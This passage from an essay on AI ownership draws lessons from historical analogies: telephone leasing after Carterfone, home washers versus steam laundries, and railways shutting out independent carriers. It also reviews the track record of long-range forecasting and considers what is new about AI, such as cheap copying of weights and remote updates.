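Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, made a cradle called the Carterfone that connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. He had sold about 3,500 by 1966. AT&T argued that its responsibility for the telephone system required absolute control over every part. It also warned that independent manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. It found that nobody had shown that harmless devices endangered the network, and that AT&T could still set reasonable standards and keep out harmful devices. The FCC struck down AT&T's whole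 ban on outside devices, not just its application to the Carterfone.

Some state regulators remained unconvinced, and in 1973 they reported that 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment showed harm to the service. The FCC examined the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the company's, according to History of Computer Communications.

Telephone ownership spread slowly even after it became legal. About 55 million consumers still leased their telephones before the break-up of AT&T in 1984, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Boost Rent on Most Home Phones* reported that a 1986 rent increase could affect nearly half of American households. Several million people were still leasing in 1996, when the FTC published a warning, *Focus on Phone Leasing*. AP's *Many still pay a price for leasing*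 reported that nearly a million people still leased in 2004, many of them over 75.

Most of these people would have saved money by buying, and some didn't know they were leasing. The FTC calculated that a purchased telephone usually paid for itself in four to six months. A standard push-button model rented for about $6 a month, so 12 years of rent came to $864 for a phone that cost perhaps $30.

The six factors would have misled a forecaster about telephone ownership in two ways. They leave out habit, which kept people renting telephones for decades after buying one became legal and cheap. People could similarly keep paying for an AI subscription long after owning a machine would cost less. The forecaster would also have counted a telephone's dependence on somebody else's network against private ownership, which in fact works well.

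### Steam laundries and washing machines

In the 1920s laundry seemed to be moving out of the home. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan writes in Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* that large steam laundries had existed in the United States since the 1860s, and that by the 1920s almost every urban neighbourhood had one. About nine million families used laundries in 1928, while 5.7 million homes had an electric washer, according to estimates in Scott (2020), *"Forced selling", domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*. The laundries were also growing faster. Their income from households roughly tripled between 1919 and 1928, while sales of electric washers rose by about 60%.

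Falling washer prices favored washing at home over sending clothes to a laundry. Laundry service cost an average family about $80 a year. In 1930 a leading manufacturer cut the price of one washer from $99.50 to $79.50, and by 1933 the cheapest washer cost $30 to $40, less than six months of laundry bills. A forecaster who looked only at economies of scale and hours of use would have predicted that laundries would win, since a family's washer stood idle for most of the week.

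The laundries survived for years despite these prices because a washer saved effort but little time. Someone had to stay with it and feed each item through a wringer between stages of the wash. Automatic washers, which eliminated that job, appeared in 1938 but remained too expensive for most families until after the Second World War.

Cowan thinks families eventually chose the washer because a housewife's work was unpaid, so they compared the price of the machine with the laundry's weekly bills without counting her time. Scott doubts that washers were clearly better value than laundries before the machines became automatic. The two explanations are compatible if Cowan's explains why families switched and Scott's explains why they took so long. In a passage quoted by *This Day in Labor History* (2013), Cowan called laundry "one of the few instances" of a household job that seemed to be leaving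 the home and then came back.

"Skill" is therefore too narrow a factor. Anyone could learn to use a wringer washer, but doing the laundry with one took most of a day. Running AI at home also takes a lot of time if the owner has to check every answer.

Local customs also affected ownership. Many white families in the American South, including working-class ones, paid Black women very low wages to do their washing, a practice that went back to slavery. Manufacturers offered the same washing machines in the South as elsewhere, but in 1947 only 36% of urban families there had one, compared with 61% nationally.

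Many women disliked having strangers handle their family's clothes, and washer salesmen exploited this, but nine million families had used laundries anyway. Privacy alone may be a weak reason to own a machine, including an AI system, when a service saves a lot of work.

Private ownership also needed someone to promote it. In 1927 about 6,800 salesmen were selling Maytag washers door to door, often by doing a household's laundry for free. A developer that gives away a model's weights has no reason to pay for such promotion, though a company selling home computers might.

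### Railways that were open to everyone

Early railway charters in Britain and the United States copied those of canals and turnpikes. Under these charters, the company would own the track and independent carriers would pay tolls to run their own wagons on it, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko in *Railroads & tolls*. Most British canal companies already worked this way, owning no boats and charging private operators to use the canals, as Lumen Learning's history course explains.

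The arrangement failed on the railways. The Stockton and Darlington, which opened in England in 1825, had a single track with only a few sidings. Independent operators ran horse-drawn coaches on the same line as the company's trains, which made scheduling very difficult, and the company soon took over all the traffic, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

At first, most railways let outside carriers move goods on their lines, but by the 1840s the companies had begun to carry goods themselves and shut the carriers out. Dougherty (2018), in a doctoral thesis at the University of York, objects that historians usually treat this change as an inevitable result of better technology. Rail was an obvious improvement for passengers but much less so for goods, and the carriers fought to keep their business. The objection is a good one, because although a single track needs somebody to control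 the timetable, whoever does so doesn't also have to own the freight business.

The factors correctly predict the outcome for railways, since the economies of scale were large and every train depended on the track. Legal permission mattered little, because carriers lost their place on lines that the law had meant them to use.

Cars, telephones and trains all need a network, but only trains ended up mostly owned by the network's owner. A likely reason is that a slow train blocks everything behind it, while drivers can overtake a slow car and a telephone that doesn't damage the network disturbs nobody. To forecast who will own AI, it therefore helps to ask whether one person's machine gets in other people's way. A home model that sorts its owner's files affects no one else, but an agent that sends thousands of requests to an online shop does, and the shop may refuse to deal with it. The FCC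 solved this problem for telephones by publishing standards that anyone's equipment can meet, and the same approach might work for agents.

### The choice of case, date and layer

People who argue from history usually choose a technology that supports what they already expect or want. Sam Altman compared AI to electricity again in 2026, and Ridyard (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, responded that electricity comes with many regulations and safety rules. Boaz Barak, who wants AI to be decentralised, likens today's systems to IBM mainframes on his blog, Windows on Theory. Ahn goes further and claims that centralised technologies often become personal ones, but he develops only one example, the personal computer, and factory electricity became more centralised.

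Some appeals to history are about societies rather than machines. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) argues that history favors a world with many competing AIs over a world with one supremely powerful AI, because societies with many centres of power have lasted longer and done more for people's freedom and well-being. That may be a good reason to want many AI systems, but it doesn't help predict whether people will own them.

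Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) complain in *AI is (not) the new* that people who compare AI to the printing press or electricity rarely specify which property they mean. They suggest distinguishing between consequences that follow from how a technology works and those that depend on people's choices. Printing made it possible to produce thousands of identical books, but splitting the Catholic Church also took translators and princes willing to protect the reformers.

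The same distinction helps with ownership. Large turbines saved coal no matter who owned them, whereas General Electric's agreement with Insull was a business decision. For AI, the savings from batching come from how chips work, but the scale of training may be more a matter of choice. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that nothing in the technology requires developers to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale, and points to Chinese developers that give away smaller models that can run on personal computers. Qadri and colleagues admit that people will disagree about what the technology requires and what is a choice.

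In a historical comparison, the choice of end date matters as much as the choice of technology. Commercial laundries were winning against home washing in 1928 but had lost by the 1960s. The history of computing up to 1984 supports distributed ownership, but if it is extended to the cloud, it supports central ownership. No end date is the natural one, so a forecast drawn from history should at least specify how many years ahead it applies.

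"Ownership" also refers to a different layer of the technology in each case. For electricity it usually means owning the generator, although factories always owned their motors. Owners of personal computers couldn't change the operating system, drivers didn't own the roads, and telephone customers never owned the exchange. Someone who predicts that AI ownership will spread as car ownership did has to explain whether the car corresponds to the chips, the weights or the agent. If it corresponds to the agent, millions of people could own one and still depend on a few companies for the weights and chips it runs on.

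### How well analogies and forecasts have done

Analogies can improve forecasts if people use them methodically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar each one was and noted how it had turned out. An administrator then turned their answers into forecasts, which were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

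Those results support using several cases rather than one, but they transfer poorly to AI. The experts were predicting particular decisions, not who would own a technology over decades. Also, nobody alive has direct experience of the competition between central power stations and isolated plants.

The record of long-range forecasts is harder to judge. Luke Muehlhauser found few lessons in it, he writes in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. People list successes or failures depending on whether they think such forecasting works. Forecasters also tend to be vague and seldom give probabilities. One predicted in 1964 that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That description could fit several decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

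Most forecasts about AI ownership are too vague to check. "AI will become personal" could describe Meta's Muse or AI running on a desktop with no internet connection. A forecaster could instead give a probability that, by the end of 2032, more than half of American households will use a general assistant that runs mainly on a machine they own.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, also paid for a study of how accurate past forecasts were. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 761 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and could check 435 of them. In general, a forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. Every method did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on trends did better than expert opinion. However, Muehlhauser doesn't find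 the study's model of guessing convincing, which casts doubt on its most encouraging result, that every method beat guessing.

Forecasters have done better with computers than with most other technologies. According to Open Philanthropy, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge 100 predictions from *The Year 2000*, a book published in 1967. The experts judged about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication to be correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* also found that forecasts were more accurate for information technologies than for physical ones.

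These successful forecasts were mostly about what machines would be able to do. In the same years, computing experts were badly wrong about who would own the machines. Ownership also depends on prices, laws and business strategy, and Mullins found that forecasts about the economy were the least accurate of all. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) quotes the harsher verdict that experts of every kind have an "almost unblemished record" of getting the long-run consequences of innovations wrong. A forecast that a $5,000 computer will run a much better model in 2030 therefore deserves more confidence than a forecast that most people will buy one.

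Historical cases can be useful despite their poor record of prediction. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics often object that the technologies are too different. Hatz replies that even without a close resemblance, analogies can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed and make ambitious ideas seem worth discussing. We can also learn from finding out why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. The load factor is a useful concept because it helps to show who has reason to own a machine, whether or not AI turns out to resemble electricity.

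### What is new about AI

**Copying.** The second Model T cost Ford nearly as much to build as the first, but anyone can copy a file of model weights for almost nothing. This pushes ownership of the weights towards many people. Linux, a free operating system written mostly by volunteers, shows how far such copying can go. It runs most of the world's web servers and is the basis of Android, which four billion smartphones use, according to IMD's *Will the AI revolution be democratized?*

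Most people who use Linux, however, do so through a company's website or phone without knowing it. Free copying spread the software much more widely than it spread control. Volunteers also can't train a frontier model in their spare time. A developer that has spent billions on one has a strong reason to keep the model file private, because the file is so easy to copy.

Suppliers can now alter a system after delivering it, which favours central control. AT&T had to find out about a forbidden device before it could disconnect it, whereas an AI company can change its assistant for every customer overnight. A company could also sell people a home AI machine and keep the power to update it, restrict it or switch it off. The buyer would legally own the machine but have little control over it. The main exception is a model whose weights are on a computer the supplier can't reach.

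AI can partly run itself, which favours private owners. Automatic washers succeeded where wringer washers had struggled because they took over the owner's part of the job. A home AI system could install its own updates, make backups and send hard tasks to a larger model. Central providers would save on staff too, but they already spread that cost over millions of customers, so a household has more to gain. An owner who couldn't check the system's work would depend on it, much as early motorists depended on their chauffeurs.

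**Self-improvement.** Developers use AI to help build better AI, which probably favours central ownership. Those with the best models and the most chips can use both to extend their lead, and can keep a new model to themselves while it helps develop the next. As progress speeds up, home models fall further behind in ability unless they trail by fewer months. Open-weight developers can also use AI in their research, and if the pace of progress doubled, halving the lag in months would keep the gap in ability the same.

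Faster progress also makes the timing of earlier changes a poor guide. Purchased power took about 20 years to go from a small share of factory power to half of it, and washing machines took even longer to displace commercial laundries. Capabilities found only in frontier AI models can reach models that run on a home computer in about a year. But people may not change their habits that quickly. Nearly a million Americans were still renting their telephones 36 years after they won the right to attach their own.
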